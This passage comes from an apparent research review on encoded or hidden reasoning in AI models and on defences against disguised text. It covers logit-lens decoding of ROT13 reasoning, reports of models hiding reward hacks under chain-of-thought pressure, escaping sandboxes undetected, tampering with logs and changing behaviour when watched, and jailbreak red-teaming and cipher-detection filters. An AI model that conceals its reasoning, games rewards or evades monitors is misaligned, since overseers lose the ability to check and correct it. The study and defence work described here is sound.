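Here h(ℓ) is the list of activations after layer ℓ, "norm" is a rescaling step, and W is the table that the model normally uses only after its last layer. The result is a probability for each token. The method needs access to the activations, but no training or key. It works only if the middle layers represent words much as the last layer does.

In ROT13, "state" becomes "fgngr", which the model probably writes as several tokens. After the first token, the last layer has to produce the next piece of "fgngr". If the middle layers still represent the English word, applying the lens to them should show "state". Fang and Marks measured this by calculating the probability that the lens gave to the English translation of each word in the reasoning, at every layer.

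That probability peaked around layer 58 of 80, nearly three-quarters of the way up the model. Gross and colleagues saw an English word at almost the same relative height in a smaller Llama model. Models outside the Llama family could behave differently.

Sample transcripts differ greatly by layer. For a question about the president in 1905, layer 40 produced mostly fragments and unrelated words, with an occasional "Roosevelt" or "President". After low-scoring tokens were removed, the layer 58 transcript included the sequence "figure out capital city state where US president 190 was born".

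The lens output is missing the last digit of the year, but the ciphertext contained "1905" in full because ROT13 changes only letters. A monitor that combined the lens output with the ciphertext could have recovered the digit.

### Rebuilding readable sentences

The lens produces a string of disconnected words, so Fang and Marks added a second stage. They took the most likely token at each position, dropped repeated words, and asked a small language model, Llama 8B, to reconstruct the original paragraph from the result. Neither stage used the cipher or any paired examples of ciphertext and English. A larger Llama model then scored the reconstruction's similarity to the true reasoning from 0 to 10.

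Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging layers 54 to 62 made little difference, but keeping only tokens whose scores passed a threshold helped significantly. As a control, Fang and Marks had the grader score pairs of transcripts from different questions. This was useful because the questions are so similar that even unrelated transcripts share many words.

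The small model that rebuilt the sentences also introduced errors. For a question about the American secretary of state in 2009, the true reasoning named only Hillary Clinton, but the lens repeatedly showed the token "Cond". The reconstruction therefore began with Condoleezza Rice and later switched to Clinton, attributing the same office to both. Rice held the post until 20 January 2009, so the main model may have been considering her as an answer without writing her name. The lens can pick up ideas like this that never reach the chain of thought, but a monitor can't use it to determine whether the model rejected them.

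In another case, the true reasoning correctly gave Sacramento as the capital of Sally Ride's home state, but the reconstruction also gave it as her birthplace. It included her correct birth year, 1951, which wasn't in the lens transcript. The small model evidently filled gaps from its own knowledge. That helps with famous people but could mislead a monitor reading an agent's plans, which may involve file names and events that no other model has information about.

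Fang and Marks name two main limits. They used a form of fine-tuning that makes only restricted changes to the weights, and they trained on enciphered versions of the model's original English reasoning. Both choices may have left the English representations in the middle layers mostly intact. They also expect that in practice, encoded reasoning would more likely arise from reinforcement learning, which could produce a more complicated scheme that doesn't map directly onto English.

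A monitor can decode ROT13 without the lens by running a program that tries every Caesar shift. Fang and Marks used an easy cipher so that they could check the results. The lens doesn't depend on the letters of the ciphertext, so it would be more valuable for an unknown cipher that takes a long time to break, but they didn't test one. They also tried activation probes, which located the passages about a given person or state.

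### How well models control the form of their reasoning

Fine-tuning shows what a developer could train a model to do, but not whether a model can change its reasoning when a prompt asks it to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, introduced CoT-Control to test this. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought. Such instructions include using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence.

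OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and measured what share of their chains of thought followed the instruction. The share ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often noted in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, and then continued to fail. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the share slightly. An automatic search for better prompts improved compliance with the instructions used in the search, but most of the improvement disappeared with new instructions, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

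All of these instructions are easier to follow than an instruction to write in cipher. A model that can't keep to lowercase in its reasoning is unlikely to keep to ROT13 when prompted, which fits Fang and Marks' failure to get open models to do so. But a model that fails when prompted might still learn through training. DeepSeek-R1 also failed to follow their prompts, yet a related model reasoned in ROT13 after about a day of fine-tuning.

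Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell in every model that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer. This may be partly because a longer chain of thought gives a model more chances to break the instruction. If a model has an independent 95% chance of following an instruction in each sentence, it will follow it throughout a 10-sentence chain 60% of the time, but throughout a 100-sentence chain only 0.6% of the time.

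Counting only perfect compliance is too strict when a model is writing a message for a person, who can cope with a few mistakes. It is more reasonable when the model is trying to hide its plans, because a single sentence in English could reveal what the rest of the ciphertext is about, or at least give a monitor a good start on working out the key.

OpenAI cautions that following a user's instruction is only a stand-in for hiding bad intentions, and that a narrow set of instructions could make controllability look higher or lower than it is. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, it began publishing controllability scores in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models.

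Scores have not stayed low for every model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody noticed at first because the test didn't exist when the model came out. He adds that Gemini models in general, even the weaker ones, have more control than OpenAI's. A developer that tests only its own models could therefore misjudge what language models can do.

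OpenAI's findings on reinforcement learning appear to conflict. In the March study, the controllability of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's November study linked it to greater control. Both findings could hold if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training on mathematics may reward any reasoning that leads to the right answer, whereas training that also rewards following instructions might teach a model to follow them in its reasoning too. OpenAI calls controllability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but still expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

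### Reasoning without writing

In May 2026, AISI warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. Taylor and colleagues have since tracked trends in this area, including how much models can do without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best model AISI had tested could do this for problems that would take about six minutes.

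Experiments such as Fang and Marks' are harder to repeat on new models, which can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra could probably name the capital of someone's home state without writing anything first, so a correct answer after ROT13 text would be almost no evidence that it had reasoned in the cipher. A useful test would need problems that the model can't solve without written reasoning, and for the strongest models those problems are now very hard.

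AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. This agrees with OpenAI's finding that control weakens as the reasoning gets longer. Both tests gave models explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out in normal use.

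A monitor that can't read a model's reasoning has to rely on the model's actions. AISI tested a monitor that saw only actions while models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

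Models also react to being watched. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when they knew about a monitor. OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with their own activity logs, but they reasoned about it in readable text. The evaluator METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with their reasoning. None of the cases in 凤凰网科技's account involves a cipher.

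A change in model design could further reduce the need for written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch story about recurrent depth, a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps. Fang and Marks describe such designs as repeating computation on the activations without producing language. The intermediate steps then leave no ciphertext to detect or decode, so a monitor would have to examine the activations or wait for the model to act.

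### Reasoning that leaves things out

Training can also make written reasoning less informative without making it look strange. The clearest example involves reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its grading to score well without doing the task properly. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) showed that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could catch reward hacking in coding tasks by reading a stronger model's chain of thought. This can work much better than checking actions alone. But according to Liu and colleagues' summary of the work, directly penalising "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent and keep misbehaving.

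Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training put pressure on the model's written thoughts. In the passage that Cheng quotes, terms related to hacking fell by 61% during the run, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process could no longer see the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the thoughts probably caused the change.

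The number of silent hacks grew even more than their share. If the 26% increase in suspicious features reflects a 26% increase in hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46. Hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about 10%, while hacking terms fell 61%. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its hacks but used far fewer of the words that a simple keyword filter would look for.

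Omission has clear advantages over a cipher for a model under pressure to hide something. It takes no extra tokens, doesn't require the model to manipulate letters accurately, and leaves text that reads as ordinary English. A monitor that can detect every cipher would still miss the omission. But a model can leave out only what it can keep track of without writing, whereas a cipher would let it write everything down.

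A single small run can't show how often this happens. OpenAI also discovered that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and its investigation concluded that the effects on monitorability were probably not substantial. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer broadly agreed, writing that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. Pressure on the chain of thought therefore doesn't always do serious damage. The effect probably depends on how strong the pressure is and what it penalises.

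### Odd words and private shorthand

Strange text in a chain of thought is not necessarily a cipher. Fang and Marks cite a 2025 report by METR that GPT-5 used the harmless-looking word "marinade" in its reasoning for unclear reasons. A cipher has a rule for turning the text back into English, but there may be no such rule for a word like "marinade". It could be a habit left over from training, a label for a step the model often takes, or filler.

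Letter counts can't flag an ordinary word like "marinade" that a model uses with a private meaning, and if the word appears only a few times, many meanings will fit. Removing the word or replacing it with a synonym is more informative. If the model's answers get worse, the word was carrying information; otherwise, it was probably a habit.

Training is also more likely to accidentally produce shorthand than a cipher. Many developers want shorter reasoning because every token costs money, and shorthand saves tokens by dropping words. A cipher uses more tokens. Fang and Marks limited the English responses in their training data to 1,200 tokens, but still had to cut off some of the ROT13 versions at 2,048. Training therefore gives a model little incentive to use a cipher unless something rewards unreadable reasoning.

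| What happens to the reasoning | What a monitor sees | Tokens compared with English | Can the text alone reveal the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes it in a classical cipher | Strange strings of letters | More | Usually, if the text is long enough |
| The model drifts into shorthand | Real words in odd places | Usually fewer | Partly, from context |
| The model leaves out the incriminating parts | Ordinary English | Fewer | No |
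| The model reasons in its activations | Little or no text | Far fewer | No |

These categories can overlap. For example, a model might reason mostly in its activations and write only a few abbreviated notes. The legibility score that Davies and Bearman propose would not detect omissions, because the remaining text is easy to follow.

### Training models to be readable again

Some of this damage may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor through compression, training against a monitor, or training on artificial documents, and monitorability improved in all three. The extra training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning was undamaged.

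Their measure is mutual information. For a chain of thought C and an output Y,

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the chain of thought, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If four outputs are equally likely, H(Y) is 2 bits. A chain of thought that shows which one will follow provides both bits, while irrelevant filler provides none. Training of this kind should therefore discourage both filler and the omission of facts that would help predict the output.

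In theory, rewarding mutual information between the chain of thought and the output would do nothing to discourage a cipher. ROT13 turns each text into exactly one other text and loses no information, so an enciphered chain of thought has the same mutual information with the output as its English version. In practice, a training program has to estimate the mutual information, and the estimate depends on which model makes it. A model that can read its own cipher would give the ciphertext full credit. A separate model that reads only English would give it less, so it would be a better choice for keeping the reasoning readable.

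## Red-team tests of safety classifiers against disguised text

From 2023 onwards, researchers found that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, worked less well on enciphered requests than on plain ones. The usual explanation is that models learn to read unusual text from a very wide range of material but learn to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. Developers have since added separate classifiers and test them by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A jailbreak is a method that gets past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most of the harmful questions in a subject, such as chemical weapons.

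### Understanding a request and refusing it

A model can refuse an enciphered request because of its content only if it understands the content. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) looked for a gap between understanding and refusal in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* They enciphered 78 harmless texts, 100 harmful instructions and 100 openings of harmful answers in nine ways, and asked five models from 2024 to decode them. If a model decodes the harmless texts but not the harmful ones, it has probably recognised the harm and declined.

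On the four simplest methods, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of the harmless texts exactly, 46% of the harmful instructions and 51% of the harmful answers. One of the four methods was unreadable to every model, which lowers all these averages. On the other three, Claude's rates were 95%, 61% and 68%. GPT-4o's rates varied much less between types of text, at 48%, 42% and 47% across all four methods.

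Some of the answers that weren't exact matches were decoding mistakes rather than refusals. On two of the three readable methods, the average similarity between Claude's answers and the harmful instructions fell to about 0.7 out of 1, which is roughly what a model would score if it refused a little over a third of the time and otherwise decoded perfectly. On the third method, the similarity stayed above 0.9, even though exact matches fell about as much as on the other two. There, Claude mostly decoded the harmful instructions with small mistakes.

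Whether a model should refuse to decode harmful text is debatable. Maskey, Dras and Naseem regard refusing to decode a harmful instruction as a mistake, because decoding an instruction doesn't carry it out. Decoding a harmful answer is different, since the result is the harmful text itself. By that standard Claude's refusals were backwards, because it refused to decode harmful instructions more often than harmful answers. If a developer monitors suspicious text by having a safety-trained model decode it, refusals will make the model fail most often on harmful text, although the developer can treat a refusal as a warning.

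The same study added safeguards to GPT-4o, including Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The table gives the percentage of texts that GPT-4o still decoded exactly.

| Safeguard | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 42 | 47 |
| Llama Guard reads the ciphertext | 48 | 41 | 48 |
| A reminder in the prompt to respond safely | 48 | 41 | 48 |
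| Llama Guard reads GPT-4o's answer | 49 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-4o checks its own answer | 48 | 6 | 2 |

Llama Guard made almost no difference when it read the ciphertext, but it stopped most of the harmful material when it read GPT-4o's answer. A statistical filter that the researchers also tried blocked harmless and harmful ciphertext alike. The output monitor had English to read because GPT-4o's task was to turn ciphertext into English, so this test doesn't show that output monitors can cope with ciphers. When a user asks for a reply in cipher, the output monitor has to read ciphertext, as Llama Guard did in the second row.

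### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Llama Guard is a general-purpose filter, and nobody had trained it on ciphers for this test. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a more demanding case. Sharma and colleagues start from a "constitution", a plain-language list of content to allow and block. For chemical weapons, the list allows explanations of school chemistry and blocks advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then writes thousands of questions and answers in each category. Other programs translate and reword these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks, so the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. Another model generates new attacks.

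The output classifier has to judge a reply before the reply is finished. During training, its estimate after t tokens is

p(t) = (1 − ω) × σ(z(t)) + ω × max[σ(z(1)), …, σ(z(t))]

Here z(t) is the classifier's raw score after t tokens, and σ turns it into a number from 0 to 1, as in the formula for activation probes. The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, so the classifier learns from its score at every position at first and later only from the highest score so far. Using the highest score matches how the system works in use, because one high score is enough to stop the reply and the system can't take back text that the user has already seen.

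Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using encodings and many other methods. A grading program compared each answer with what an unguarded model would write. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. One initially appeared to, but the researchers found that a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

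The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which no company could accept in a product. The result therefore shows how robust such classifiers can be when false positives hardly matter. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to the compute required. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95% of attacks of kinds absent from its training data, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%.

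The researchers' attacks included ciphers, but the 95% is an average over every kind of disguise and rewording. If 5% of attempts get through and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 has a 64% chance of at least one success. A universal jailbreak is harder because the same method has to keep working, and no single transformation in the test got the model to answer all ten questions.

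On a sample of attacks from the bounty programme, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% when an input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. Most of the added protection therefore came from the input classifier, and an attacker who gets a disguised request past it has bypassed that protection.

### Judging a reply together with its prompt

Training cannot remove the output classifier's blind spot for coded replies, because the classifier does not receive the prompt. If the same text is harmless after one prompt and dangerous after another, the classifier gives it the same score both times, so it either lets the dangerous reply through or blocks the harmless one.

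The output classifier could in theory break a cipher, but it would have to do so while the reply was still arriving, and it was a smaller model than the input classifier.

The exchange classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues introduced in January 2026, avoids this problem because it also sees the prompt. As the model writes, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens in the context of everything before it. The system stores earlier computation, so the classifier doesn't have to reprocess the prompt each time. The researchers reused their input classifier without special training. They expected this to help with requests that attackers had scattered in pieces, because the text the model reassembles often resembles the ciphers that the classifier had learned to block.

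None of this requires the classifier to decode anything, which matters because small models are poor at decoding. Anthropic built its first exchange classifier from Claude Haiku 3.5 and later ones from Claude Haiku 4.5, and Haiku 4.5 did very badly on the *GardenBench* cipher problems. A classifier of this kind probably detects a cipher from the part of the prompt that sets it up. It would then be mostly unable to interpret the enciphered reply, and would presumably have some trouble distinguishing people who are setting puzzles from people who are hiding something.

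### Thirteen discoveries against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by red-teaming. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about the same four kinds of weapons. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats, so neither could gain an advantage by refusing more often.

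Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The second rate is a little under half the first. Both counts are small, however, and chance affects small counts a great deal. If discoveries are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

P(n discoveries) = e^(−μ) × μⁿ / n!

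where μ is the number to expect on average. A count of 13 is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any μ from 6.9 to 22.2, and a count of 2 with any from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by the number of queries gives the intervals in the table, which also includes two later systems. All rates are per thousand queries.

| System | Discoveries | Queries | Rate | 95% interval | Share of real traffic refused |
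|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output pair | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The first two intervals overlap almost completely. Overlap alone isn't conclusive, but a direct test also finds no clear difference between the two designs. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries in this comparison, so if the designs were equally robust, it should have accounted for about 3.7 of the 15 discoveries. It would have accounted for two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore gives some reason to prefer the exchange classifier but can't rule out luck.

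Pooling the three newer systems' results strengthens the case for them. Together they had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries, and a split at least that favourable to them would arise by chance only about 4% or 5% of the time. Before the later campaigns, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the marking scheme. Those changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the low rates more impressive. However, the older pair protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this difference matters much, because in the earlier research the whole system's robustness had depended mainly on the classifiers.

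Whatever the counts, the exchange classifier should be better in principle at recognising coded replies, since it has more to go on.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, which uses a low-compute activation probe as its first stage. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, but no method that answered all eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries.

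Cunningham and colleagues compare that figure with the 0.38% from the 2025 research. The improvement looks more modest in the table, where their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the fall in refusals therefore came before the switch to exchange classifiers. The final system refuses slightly more than the plain exchange classifier did, but its safeguards need about a fortieth of the computing power.

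The bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in 569,000 queries. According to a footnote in the same paper, expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What a disguise costs the model

A disguise can get past a classifier and still be of little use, because it makes the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but when the researchers disguised the questions and answers in two ways that attackers had used, its score fell to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other.

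Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Claude normally scores 49.2 points above that. The milder disguise cut this margin to 24 points, about half its normal size, and the harsher one cut it to 7.3 points, about 15%. Someone who relied on the harsher disguise for technical advice would have received answers only slightly better than guesses, and in most cases could not have checked them.

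Both disguises scattered the request in pieces and changed the form of the reply, and either step may have caused the loss. Neither was a classical cipher, so we can't infer from these figures what Claude Opus 4 would have scored in a Caesar cipher. The figures do show that the loss varies widely from one disguise to another, which is why Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find disguises that lower the model's score less.

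Disguising an answer probably also reduces its quality less as models improve, since several can now apply unfamiliar cipher rules to single words almost without error. A developer who counts on disguised answers being poor is relying on a weakness that other researchers are working to remove. Nobody seems to have repeated the science test on a 2026 model with a classical cipher. The experiment would be fairly simple and would be more informative about the danger than another decoding benchmark.

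### Deployed safeguards in 2026

Most models on the market have different safeguards from the ones in Anthropic's experiments, and outside testers have found large differences between companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for the research organisation FAR.AI in June and July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, 17 of which change the form of a request, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image. They combined these into 1,000 random attacks and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer chose. No attack used more than one change of form, because combining several tended to produce prompts that the models couldn't follow.

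An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects. The testers found no universal attacks against Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. They found 63 among the random attacks and 385 among the expert's 500 against Grok 4.5, and 18 and 231 respectively against Gemini 3.1 Pro. So whether disguised text gets past the safeguards depends heavily on the company. Timm and colleagues note that the weaker systems could use defences that their competitors have already described publicly.

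The zeros don't rule out universal jailbreaks. If the random attacks fairly represent all the possible combinations, up to 0.3% of combinations could work even though none of the 1,000 tested did. With more than 100 million combinations, that could mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The automatic graders were also cautious, missing 23.6% of the real successes in a check against human judgement. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that really worked 90% of the time would score about 69% and would not count as universal. The test disguised requests, so it is mainly evidence about whether models and input classifiers recognise disguised requests, and weaker evidence about replies in cipher.

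Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they require far more resources to run. This omission favours the defenders. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites research in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against defences with reported attack success rates near zero in fixed tests. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

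### Who attacks, and for how long

The number of failed attacks is a poor measure of safety when attackers differ widely in skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes tests of classifiers that block help with hacking. Participants in a public bounty programme made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and had only two successes on single tasks, both among the simpler ones. But red-teamers at AISI needed only a few hours to get answers to individual hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a complete one.

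The two results are compatible because the tests had different requirements. The bounty hunters had to get the model to complete a whole task. They had no direct programming access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A determined attacker might not face these restrictions. Most of the bounty hunters were also attacking Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself.

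Fable 5's launch shows how quickly outsiders can find what testers missed. Anthropic and its partners spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model's safeguards in the weeks before its release on 9 June. Within three days, the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed them. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the narrow method gave access only to routine defensive work, and weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that making any model completely robust is "probably impossible".

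Results also become outdated quickly and don't carry over well between subjects. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the FAR.AI talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to break on a narrow set of biological questions but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

Newer models aren't always safer. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker and had a panel of five models judge the answers. On matched attacks, robustness rose markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that gain. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that finding covers only the most severe cybersecurity failures, while the study counted harmful answers of every kind.

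All of these tests involve a user who wants something from the model, rather than a model that enciphers text on its own initiative. In the latter case, the exchange classifier loses its main advantage because no prompt has to explain the cipher.

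## Detection experiments: letter counts, token counts and perplexity

When no prompt explains a cipher, a monitor must detect the ciphertext from the reply alone. Letter counts can help, but one measure based on them, the index of coincidence, misses simple substitution and is unreliable on short texts. Newer filters count tokens or measure how well a language model predicts the text. They do well in published tests, where a large share of the texts are disguised. In real traffic, almost none are, so even a filter that scores well in tests could raise mostly false alarms.

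### Characters per token

A tokenizer builds its list of tokens by repeatedly merging strings that often occur together in a large body of text, which is why ciphertext breaks into shorter pieces than English does. In October 2025, Zychlinski and Kainan turned this into a filter. It computes

characters per token = characters in the text / tokens in the text

and flags any text that scores below a threshold. Their example passage of 613 characters averages 4.8 characters per token in English and 2.1 after a Caesar shift.

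The calculation takes almost no extra compute, since a language model has to tokenize its input anyway. For replies, the monitor should retokenize the finished text, because a model can produce the same string from different token sequences.

To test the filter, Zychlinski and Kainan took 19,816 English prompts from seven public collections. They disguised each one in five ways: a Caesar shift of 3, reversal, Leetspeak, Base64 and binary code. That gave about 120,000 texts in all. They then found the best threshold for each of four tokenizers.

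| Tokenizer | Threshold | Accuracy, reversed text | Accuracy, each other disguise | Accuracy, all five together | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is inferred from the others. Each single-disguise accuracy was measured on equal numbers of plain and disguised prompts. For any one tokenizer, four very different disguises give the same accuracy to one decimal place. This suggests that the filter caught nearly all of those disguised texts and that its errors were plain prompts it wrongly flagged. If so, the false-positive rate is twice the error rate, because half the prompts are plain. The accuracies for all five disguises together fit this explanation. Plain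 prompts are only a sixth of that set, so the same false alarms lower the accuracy by less.

Zychlinski and Kainan chose each threshold on the same texts they used to score it. This probably inflated the results very little, because they fit only one number to many texts.

The filter worked on texts as short as about three tokens, which is roughly six characters of Caesar text. Letter counts are unreliable even at 26 letters. A tokenizer does better because its list of tokens reflects which strings of letters are common, whereas the index of coincidence uses only single-letter counts.

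Thresholds don't carry over from one tokenizer to another. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark covering 30 languages, found that English averages about 3.1 characters per token in Claude 4.7 and 4.8, compared with about 4.2 to 4.8 in other models. GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92 is just below the Claude average, so it would presumably flag a lot of ordinary English if applied to those Claude models.

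### Mixed text and other scripts

A monitor that averages over a whole reply can miss a short ciphertext. At the rates in the 613-character example, about half the characters have to be ciphertext before the average falls below GPT-4o's threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore suggest a sliding window. The monitor computes the average for tokens 1 to 5, then for tokens 2 to 6 and so on, and flags the text if any window's average falls below the threshold. They illustrate this with one mixed text.

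As with letter counts, each extra window adds a chance of a false alarm. A 1,000-token reply contains 200 non-overlapping windows of five tokens. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 18% of such replies would trigger at least one. The real rate could easily be higher, since five ordinary tokens may include an unusual surname or part of a web address. Longer windows are less noisy, but a short ciphertext may not lower their average enough to be detected.

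The basic filter fails on languages such as Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan fix this with a second tokenizer, from OpenAI's older GPT-2 model. Computers store a Chinese character as several bytes, and GPT-2's tokenizer often puts these bytes into separate tokens. Each token, decoded alone, produces at least one character, so the pieces add up to more characters than the original text had:

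ratio = total length of the tokens, decoded one at a time / length of the text

English, Caesar text and Base64 have one byte per character. A three-character Chinese greeting takes six tokens, so it has at least two bytes per character. The monitor can therefore limit the characters-per-token test to text with one byte per character. GPT-2's tokenizer splits some scripts even more finely. According to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), it needs 19 times as many tokens for sentences in Shan, a language of Myanmar, as for the same sentences in English.

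This fix prevents false alarms by leaving such text unexamined. Zychlinski and Kainan set aside enciphered Chinese and Arabic because they saw no concrete evidence of how often such attacks succeed. A company with many users in those languages would need a separate test for them.

### Perplexity

An older approach uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens,

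log(perplexity) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested perplexity filters on gibberish rather than ciphertext. An optimisation program had added the gibberish to harmful prompts to stop models from refusing them. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful prompts, and the filters caught practically all the prompts with gibberish. But the filters also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, averaged over five models, or 8.9% when they checked ten tokens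 at a time. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one query in ten, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences instead.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports similar results from tests on emails with malicious instructions for an AI assistant. A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless emails caught 69% of the attacks containing random-looking tokens on one Gemini 1.5 model and 75% on another, but it caught none of the attacks in readable language.

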